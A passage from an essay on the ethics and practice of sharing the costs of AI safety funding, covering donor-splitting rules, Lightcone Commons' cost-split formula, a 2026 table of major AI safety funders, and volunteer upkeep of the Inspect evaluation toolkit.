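The policy didn't last long. Since 2016, Good Ventures has based its budget for GiveWell's charities on its total giving and its other priorities, not on the size of their funding gaps. The sums have also grown a lot. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the total commitment for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion. Part of the aim is to create larger projects for future donors to support, in contrast to the concern that a big gift will drive them away.

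### Whether half was a fair share

Ben Hoffman, one of the main critics of the 2015 policy, objects in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism* that it amounts to a tough negotiating position adopted before anyone had checked whether other donors were cooperating. If small donors would have kept giving anyway, Good Ventures was needlessly leaving good programmes without money. He thinks it should have funded the charities fully, watched how other donors responded and become tougher only if they withdrew.

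Hoffman also argues that 50% was too low even as a fair share. Good Ventures had about $10 billion to give away. Spread over 20 years, that is $500 million a year. Other donors gave GiveWell's charities about $40 million in 2015. If each side pays in proportion to what it can give, Good Ventures' share is

*500 ÷ (500 + 40) = about 93%*

Hoffman expected other donors to give less in a normal year but allowed for some growth in their giving, and settled on "well in excess of 80%." He also checked this by comparing contributions with what each donor could give. About $50 million was a tenth of what Good Ventures could give in a year. Someone who earns $80,000 and gives away $8,000 would match that proportion by giving these charities $800, and he guessed that most of their donors already gave much more.

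The 93% figure comes from comparing the $500 million Good Ventures could give to all causes with the $40 million other people gave to GiveWell's charities alone. Those people presumably gave to other causes too. If their total giving was $125 million, Good Ventures' share would be 80%, and if it was $500 million, the share would be half. Hoffman suggests surveying donors about their total giving, which would be a much better basis for the calculation.

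He is probably right that 50% was too low on any rule based on ability to pay. But GiveWell also wanted a share that would still make sense after individual giving had grown for years, and a share based on current gifts would have rewarded individuals for giving less.

Hoffman argues in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that a large funder can discourage others from investigating projects as well as from funding them. He knew of several cases in which people were reluctant to look into a possible project because they worried about interfering with the Open Philanthropy Project, which advised Good Ventures. For AI safety, the lost investigation may matter more than the lost money, since small donors who investigate unusual projects can find things a foundation has missed.

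GiveWell also asked Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, about splitting. According to *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), he had never come across it as a strategy but considered it defensible. The large donor announces a figure first, so thousands of small donors can see what is left for them without negotiating. He compared it to a rule that economists call 1/n, under which each of n people who can't talk to each other does one nth of the job. The job gets done if everyone follows the rule.

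Ali thought funging might work for a couple of years before people realized that their gifts didn't matter. He based this partly on experiments, in which players take time to adjust to new incentives. His prediction gives some support to GiveWell's caution, but he had no data on GiveWell's own donors.

The notes also describe a compromise. The large donor pays half the gap, waits for others to give, and then pays half of what is still missing. If small donors gave the testing fund $4 million, the wealthy donor would pay $5 million and later another $500,000, bringing the fund to $9.5 million. Ruth's $1,000 would add $500 to the fund. Instead of making the second payment, the donor could promise to bring the fund up to at least 80% of the budget. Ruth's gift would then add nothing if the small donors together gave less than $3 million, but its full value once they had given more than that.

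### How splitting can turn into funging

Splitting works as intended if the funding gap disappears at the end of the year. If the gap carries over, the large donor still offsets small gifts, but more slowly.

Suppose a wealthy donor pays half of whatever the testing fund still needs each January. In December, Ruth gives $1,000 towards equipment the fund will keep needing until it can afford it. The fund's shortfall in January is $1,000 smaller because of her, so the donor pays $500 less. A year later the shortfall is still $500 smaller than it would have been, so the donor pays $250 less, and the year after that $125 less. By then, the fund has only $125 more than it would have had without Ruth's gift.

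Her gift has a lasting effect only if it pays for something that would otherwise never have happened. If a fraction x of the fund's unmet needs lapses each year before the wealthy donor pays, the part of her gift that makes a permanent difference is

*2x ÷ (1 + x)*

If 10% of needs lapse each year, $182 of her $1,000 makes a permanent difference. If 25% lapse, it is $400, and if 50% lapse, it is $667.

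GiveWell noticed in 2014 that a gift in one year might reduce what Good Ventures gave in the next, but considered the link very indirect. That view is reasonable if the large donor rounds its grants and circumstances change a lot from year to year, but less so if the donor recalculates the same funding gap every year and pays half of it.

Much AI safety work quickly loses its value. A test of a new model is most useful before the model is released, and may be worthless a year later. Gifts for such work are much harder to offset in later years than gifts towards an endowment or a large computer cluster. A large donor who wants to avoid this offsetting can pay half of each year's *new* needs, or commit in advance to a fixed sum for several years.

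### Splitting the bill by budget

Some AI safety funders now use a more formal rule. In 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons, a platform for donors to fund projects together. Its website gives the giver's dilemma as one of the reasons, explaining that investors want to be first into a good company, but in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last."

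Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform where funders list projects in order of priority and state, for each one, the amount at which they would rather give the next dollar to something else. Funders can also hand part of their budget to evaluators, who draw up their own lists. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in that round.

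In Habryka's example, one funder wants a project to get $100,000 and another wants it to get $150,000. Suppose the first is giving away $3 million and the second $1 million.

| | Funder with $3 million | Funder with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the project to get | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Pays towards the first $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Pays towards the next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Pays in total | $75,000 | $75,000 |
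| Part of budget | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The two funders pay the same amount, although one has three times as much to give. The smaller funder pays a larger share of its budget because it alone wants, and so pays for, the last $50,000 of work. Each funder pays 2.5% of its budget toward the work they both want.

The process fits the experimental findings on conditional cooperation. Funders can see how the cost would be split before they commit any money. If one of them changes a budget or a list, the others can respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved their final grants. After that, any funder who doesn't pay within two months can never take part again. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pledged $10 million for the first round on the condition that other funders put in $10 million too.

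The rule still depends on funders being honest about what they want. If the larger funder in the example pretended not to care about the project, the smaller one would pay the whole $150,000. The project would get just as much, and the larger funder would have another $75,000 for something else. The smaller funder has less to gain from lying, because if it hid its interest entirely, the project would get only $100,000.

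One of the first-round evaluators admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. That may be true in a small group where funders read each other's lists and meet again every three months. In a larger group, it would be harder to tell a funder who is pretending to think a project is weak from one who really does.

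### Fairness or coordination among the willing

Lightcone Commons says it aims to get everyone to pay their fair share, and that its rule is imperfect but good enough. The rule is clearly fair in one way, because it is public, it applies to everyone who joins, and as long as funders are honest about their priorities, nobody has to pay alone for work that several of them want. It also provides the kind of agreed plan that Schroeder thinks a group needs before its members have definite shares.

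But the rule is based on what people have decided to give, not what they could give. Suppose two funders each have $20 million in the bank. If one brings $3 million to the round and the other brings $1 million, the first pays three quarters of every cost they share. If the first had brought only $1 million, they would have split those costs equally. Funders therefore pay more because they are generous, and the rule doesn't account for how large a sacrifice $1 million is for each of them.

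People who stay away have no share, so if the testing fund's costs were split this way, the 4,000 donors would divide the bill among themselves without counting the other 6,000. This is the same as Cullity's new group, except that nobody on the platform has to give more than the budget they chose, so the bill can't keep growing for the last few people willing to pay.

For the same reason, the rule fits well with a cumulative limit. A funder decides on a total, for whatever reason, and the platform helps decide where it goes. When someone else shares the cost of a project, the funder usually puts the savings toward the next project on their list. So an unfair split would mostly reduce funders' influence over which projects get money, rather than their own standard of living.

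Ruth's complaint about the 6,000 is more serious because they spend their $1,000 on themselves, while Alice and Bob would each spend the money they saved on another good cause. A rule for splitting bills can stop people like Alice and Bob from each waiting for the other to pay, but it can't make people contribute if they would rather give nothing, and it doesn't determine how much Alice and Bob should have set aside for giving.

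## What the rules ask of small contributors to AI safety

### Who pays in late 2026

A few very large donors supply most of the charitable money for AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders as of 1 November, including Manifund itself, a platform where people can fund projects directly. The totals below are sums of the bulletin's figures, many of which are estimates.

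| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker for Good Ventures and other donors | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | Not listed | $100M |
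| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grants from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform for funders who split costs | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders | | About $17M | About $53M |
| Total | | About $566M | About $1.85B |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It gave 72% of the 2025 total and will probably give 54% of the 2026 total. The field depends on even fewer people than the table suggests. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn is paying the other $34 million, and both are funding Lightcone Commons.

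Coefficient Giving's own figures are close to Manifund's. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure covers only technical safety, security and training people for the field. Manifund added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

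But not all of the $1 billion Coefficient has committed will be spent this year. It includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient's public lists show only about $287 million in grants for 2026 so far, partly because they omit its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution.

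Other figures for 2026 are less reliable. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but it hasn't published a list of them. The $250 million figure is Manifund's estimate. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down.

The table also counts some money twice. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has made $2.8 million in grants through Manifund this year, out of about $7 million Manifund has moved in total. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants and has its own row. Manifund thinks such repeats hardly affect the overall picture, and the ones it names are small next to $1.85 billion. There may be larger repeats among the advisers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million across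 all causes from donors other than Good Ventures, and some of those donors could be clients of other organisations in the table.

The risk of counting the same money more than once is greater when grantees' announcements are added to funders' totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund among the research group's supporters. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn had also paid into the AI Safety Fund, so the same dollar could appear in three announcements.

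### Money from governments and AI companies

Governments and AI companies also pay for some shared research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, leads a joint fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at more than £27 million for over 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That announcement, from February 2026, promised a second round in the summer, but the project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. The fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so adding the £27 million to Manifund's total would count some money twice.

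Four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. With help from several philanthropies, the fund raised just over $10 million. It gave a total of more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, and reserved the rest for narrow, urgent problems, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. By comparison, the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million for AI safety in September 2026.

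That comparison looks bad for the companies, but it leaves out what they spend on their own safety teams and the computing power they give away, such as the $250 million worth that the chipmaker NVIDIA promised to British safety and security research over five years. Without a full account of both, nobody can tell whether the companies are paying a fair share.

### Where small donors can still give

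In 2025, the best-known fund for small donors was Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which covered risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview reported that 2,171 donors gave it $1.5 million that year, an average of about $690 each. A few large gifts could have raised this average well above what most donors gave, and only part of the money went to AI safety. In August 2026, Coefficient committed money at a rate of about $1.5 million every three hours. To match the increase that Manifund expects from Coefficient this year, roughly 860,000 more people would have to give $690 each.

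Longview Philanthropy is closing its *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview explains that it is better placed to advise major donors, and that a public fund for several causes needs sustained time and attention. The last round of grants will use money received by 30 September 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants totalling nearly $35 million since 2017. Its managers said it closed partly because making grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics was difficult from inside a larger charity. They also had other work that they thought would do more good. EA Funds, which ran the fund, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. It chose a new name because people associated the old one so closely with the old fund's managers.

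Both funds closed mainly because of demands on their managers, not because they had run out of good projects. Making a $40,000 grant takes about as much judgement whether the money comes from 60 small gifts or one large one, but the small gifts bring more correspondence. An organisation that can move $200 million by advising a few rich people has an obvious reason to drop a fund that raises $1.5 million.

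The closures also affected Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which had relied on these two funds to choose its grants. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. If Ruth gives to the Risks and Resilience Fund now, any of her money meant for AI safety will probably stay in the fund until evaluations finish in early 2027. Longview still suggests the Risks and Resilience Fund to former donors, though it hasn't evaluated the fund in depth.

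| Route | Smallest gift | What to know |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Any size | About $1M to start with; no published grants by 1 November |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | No minimum listed | AI money will probably wait until 2027 |
| Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund | No minimum listed | Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated it |
| Manifund | No minimum listed | Donors choose a project, or a person to choose for them |
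| Lightcone Commons | A real chance of giving $50,000 in a round | No strict rule |
| Longview's private funds | Over $100,000 | Reports go only to donors |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $250,000 a year | For donors who want to work with its staff |

Donors can also give directly to an organisation. Epoch AI's *Funders* mentions small gifts from individuals but lists only those of $70,000 or more. Founders Pledge is perhaps the closest match among the pooled funds for someone who wants to pay for testing. Some of its grants in early 2026 were to help government bodies that have the authority to test advanced models but too few staff to do it well.

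Ruth can still give her $1,000, but she has less help in choosing where, because the funds with the most experienced staff mostly want donors who can give at least $50,000.

### Who looks after the free tests

People also contribute by writing and repairing software. The best-documented example is Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models, which UK AISI released in May 2024 and now develops with Meridian Labs. Its companion project, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research dropped its own system after trying Inspect for three months, and that METR, which measures what AI models can do, built its testing platform on Inspect.

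More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page lists about 3.7 million downloads in 30 days, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users could be a tiny fraction of that, and we can't work out what proportion of them contribute. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites studies finding that in open-source software generally, most users are passive and a few core developers do most of the work.

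Much of the work on Inspect Evals was paid. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes groups of five to ten volunteer engineers who spent five weeks turning published tests into working code under a project manager. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Even so, the computing for a full run cost too much, so contributors often checked a test on only 10% to 20% of its questions or spent at most $100.

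By September 2025, the maintainers were short of money. Arcadia Impact (2025), the charity then in charge, had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time posts for the next three months and got 1.2. Arcadia had only about two thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer most requests on time, so it asked Manifund's donors for $50,000. People who give away small budgets on the platform provided the money, and two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, said a larger funder should take over.

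The engineer Anthony Duong planned to work on Inspect for two months but stayed for seven, contributing 56 accepted changes to the toolkit and related projects. Two grants of $10,000 covered some of this time, but five months were unpaid. Duong gave $15,000 a month as an industry salary, which values the unpaid work at $75,000. This is one case, and few volunteers give nearly as much. But the leaders interviewed for *Invisible Labor* (2025) were also mostly paid by employers outside open source, and contributed out of commitment.

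Projects often fail when nobody does this work. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found that 53% of about 60 free tools for finding bias in AI systems became inactive within three years. Popular projects can fail too. In a study that *TwoStepDemocracy* cites, the core developers of 315 out of 1,932 popular projects had left, and new developers rescued only 128 of those 315 projects.

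Volunteers aren't always useful, though, because somebody has to check what they write. An earlier version of Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* invited fixes to existing tests but not code for new ones. Generality Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the project, accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (November 2026). Anyone else can report a fault and upload records that show it.

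### Four contributors

Suppose the testing fund charges everyone 1% of income, and the bill rises to 2.5% for those who are willing to cover what others don't pay. Ruth's figures are the same as before. The others are:

- **Imran**, who also earns $100,000 and has a $5,000 limit, and spends 200 hours a year repairing the fund's tests for free. The fund would pay $50 an hour for this work, and he turns down freelance jobs at the same rate to do it.
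- **A company** with 12 employees that makes a chatbot for clinics. It has $2 million in revenue and $100,000 in profit, and using the free tests saves it $30,000 a year.
- **Mei**, an engineer at a leading AI company, who earns $300,000 and owns $4 million of its stock, which she can sell.

| Contributor | Left under a limit | Fair share | Share plus slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $800 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
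| Imran | 100 hours, if he gives nothing else | 20 hours | 50 hours |
| The company | Unclear | $1,000 of profit or $20,000 of revenue | $2,500 or $50,000 |
| Mei | $15,000 if she copies Ruth's 5%, but probably far more | $3,000, counting only her salary | $7,500, counting only her salary |

Imran has done ten times his fair share and twice what a $5,000 limit could require. He may cut back, and he doesn't owe the fund money as well. But this assumes every hour is a sacrifice. Duong's goals included building a career in AI testing, and if Imran expects his unpaid work to lead to a better job, some of that work is an investment.

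A limit on beneficence doesn't suit the company, because the limit exists to protect a person's friendships and projects, and a company has none. Fair play suits it better, because the company chose to use the tests and saves money by using them. If it gave 1% of its revenue, it would still save $10,000 overall. If it gave 2.5%, it would pay $20,000 more than it saves, and on Cullity's account of free riding it could fairly refuse to give that much.

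For Mei, what to measure matters more than which rule to use. Her share is $3,000 if only her salary counts. If she gave 2.5% of her stock each year, as Giving What We Can suggests for people who pledge wealth, she would give $100,000, about as much as 145 average donors give to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Copying Ruth's 5% of income, which would be $15,000 a year, makes little sense for Mei because she could give far more and still see her friends and learn the violin. Cullity's test would therefore give her a much higher limit. If she couldn't sell the stock yet, she could reasonably promise to give later, but the price might fall first and the need for testing might be more urgent now.

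Mei may also have a duty, separate from beneficence, to help pay for controlling a danger that her own work increases. Astralis would not accept her money, because it refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees, presumably to stay independent of them.

People like Mei could soon matter more than everyone else in the table combined. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. One percent of the lower figure is $370 million a year.

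### How each rule performs

A good rule should produce a figure that people can calculate, and it should still work when others refuse to contribute. It should also give proper credit for time and computing power, and ensure that the testing gets done.

| Test | Cumulative limit | Fair share | Taking up the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people work out the figure? | Yes, once they choose a limit | Only with a budget and a division key | Only if they also know who has paid |
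| Does it hold when others default? | Yes | Yes | No, it rises each time someone drops out |
| How do time and computing power count? | By what the giver loses | By what the fund saves | By what the fund saves |
| Does the testing get done? | Only if the limits happen to add up to enough | Only if everybody pays | Usually, while enough people keep paying |

**Working out how much to give** is easiest under a limit only for people like Ruth, who can look at her bank statements. Imran has to guess how much he gave up by spending an evening programming, and Mei's wealth may change by a million dollars in a year. A share is simpler for Imran, because the fund can tell him what his hours are worth. Nobody can calculate a share for AI safety as a whole, because the right total is unknown.

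When others don't give their share, giving a fixed amount protects the giver but leaves the fund short. Making up the shortfall fixes this but can put a great deal of work on one person. If Imran were one of five volunteers doing 200 hours each and the other four left, covering for them would leave him with 1,000 hours of repairs. Some volunteers in that position leave too, and a free tool can end up abandoned as a result.

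People who contribute time or computing power need to record what they give up separately from what the fund gains. Suppose the company lets the fund use its idle computers at weekends. This might cost the company $200 in electricity and save the fund $3,000, so only $200 would count toward any limit on the company's costs, while the saving would cover three times a $1,000 share. But if Imran pays $100 for a test run that the maintainers have to repeat, he has lost $100 and the fund has gained nothing.

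Sharing results is often the cheapest contribution. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the infrastructure for testing AI as a public good that everyone needs but no single organization has enough reason to build alone. It introduces a public database where people can deposit test results in a common format. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, and rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at a conservative estimate. The chatbot company has already paid for its tests, so uploading the results would take an employee only an hour or two. But some results in the database may not save anyone much, because 98% of entries don't record which service ran the model, and the choice of service can affect the score.

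A limit or a share alone does badly at getting the testing done, because people can give all that either one requires and still leave the fund short of money.

### The share as the norm and the limit as the ceiling

One way to fix this is to combine the rules. People normally pay their fair share. If others default and the missing money would pay for something important, they pay more, but never more than they have left under their limit. A person then owes

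*the smaller of B and (L − G)*

where L and G are the limit and past giving, as before, and B is their part of the bill. B equals the fair share when everyone pays, and it rises when others don't.

It is important that B can rise, because if the share were a second ceiling, everyone would owe whichever figure was smaller, and the fund would get less than with shares alone. If all 10,000 people were willing to pay their $1,000 shares but half had only $800 left under their limits, the fund would get $9 million instead of $10 million.

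When B can rise, the rule does much better. Suppose only 4,000 people are willing to pay. Half have $1,000 left under their limits and half have $3,000. Together they can give $8 million, twice what they would raise by stopping at their shares. Another 20 people like Mei, giving $100,000 each, could cover the rest. The extra cost falls on people who are well below their limits, so Imran doesn't have to do another 800 hours.

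The rule still requires people to be honest, because nobody can see anyone else's limit and a donor who doesn't want to pay more can always claim to have reached it. Publishing limits might help, just as the 10% pledge gives people a public figure to live up to. Mei could also adopt a low limit in good faith because everyone around her has one. A rich person's limit needs more scrutiny than Ruth's because much more money depends on it.

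Another problem is that the amount Ruth owes depends on the order in which she gives. She owes the fund only $800 because she gave $4,200 to other causes first. If the fund's appeal had come in January, she would have owed the full $1,000. She could avoid this problem by setting aside money for her shares at the start of each year and giving away the rest as she likes. If she uses the testing tools herself, fair play gives her a stronger reason to set that money aside.

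This works only if the shares add up to no more than the limit. If ten funds each had a good claim to 1% of Ruth's income, she would owe $10,000, and her limit would cover only half of that. If she and everyone else paid each fund half its share, all ten would be half funded. Either Ruth's limit is too low, or ten funds are too many to support by voluntary giving and some of them need money from taxes or a levy on AI companies.

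A volunteer can apply the same rule to hours. Imran would normally do 20 hours. He would do more if the tests were about to stop working and nobody else could repair them, and he could stop at 100 with a clear conscience. He should probably warn the maintainers a few months before he stops, because they need time to find someone else. The company's ceiling is the $30,000 that the tests save it, at least if fair play is its only reason to pay.

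### Work that large donors don't fund

One objection to all of this is that Coefficient could pay for the entire testing fund with 1% of what it expects to commit this year. Perhaps Ruth should look for work that large donors can't or won't support, instead of worrying about her share of this budget.

Small, early projects are the usual example. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether someone can try out an idea, and that many large institutions don't make grants of that size. There is some evidence that good projects go unfunded. In 2026, a new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost roughly $1.8 million, slightly more than the Emerging Challenges Fund raised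 in 2025.

Some of those projects may have found money elsewhere, and large donors are already moving into this area. BlueDot, with Coefficient's support, had made 1,181 quick grants by November, averaging about $3,000. So small donors have a smaller funding gap to fill than they did five years ago, at least for people changing careers or trying out an idea.

Small donors have a stronger case for funding work that large donors avoid for reasons other than size. A foundation may not want to support a political campaign or a critic of its own grantees. A researcher who studies AI companies may not want to depend on people who own shares in them. Coefficient takes this worry seriously enough that it gives its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity by default. Thousands of small donors with no stake in the industry could offer independence that no single rich donor can.

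Such work is hard to find. EA Funds warns that people who give on their own tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what needs their money least. EA Funds has a reason to say this, since it wants donations to its own fund, but the point is plausible. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint and that it expects to turn down even some good proposals. Ruth has only her evenings, so she can't investigate everything if a foundation with a billion dollars can't. A donor who knows a field well has an advantage. Imran would notice that a widely used test was about to break months before any foundation did.

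The funding of Inspect Evals in 2025 is a good model. The main funder had cut back, the work was useful to many organisations, and a few people who knew the field quickly provided $50,000. They did not agree to fund it permanently, and they said that someone richer should take over.

This objection has much more effect on where Ruth should give than on how much. She has a full-time job and no special knowledge of AI, so she would probably do best to let someone who already looks for neglected projects choose for her. That could be one of the people who give out money through Manifund, or the Transformative AI Fund once it has published enough grants for her to judge it. Fair play leaves the chatbot company less freedom than Ruth to redirect its payment.
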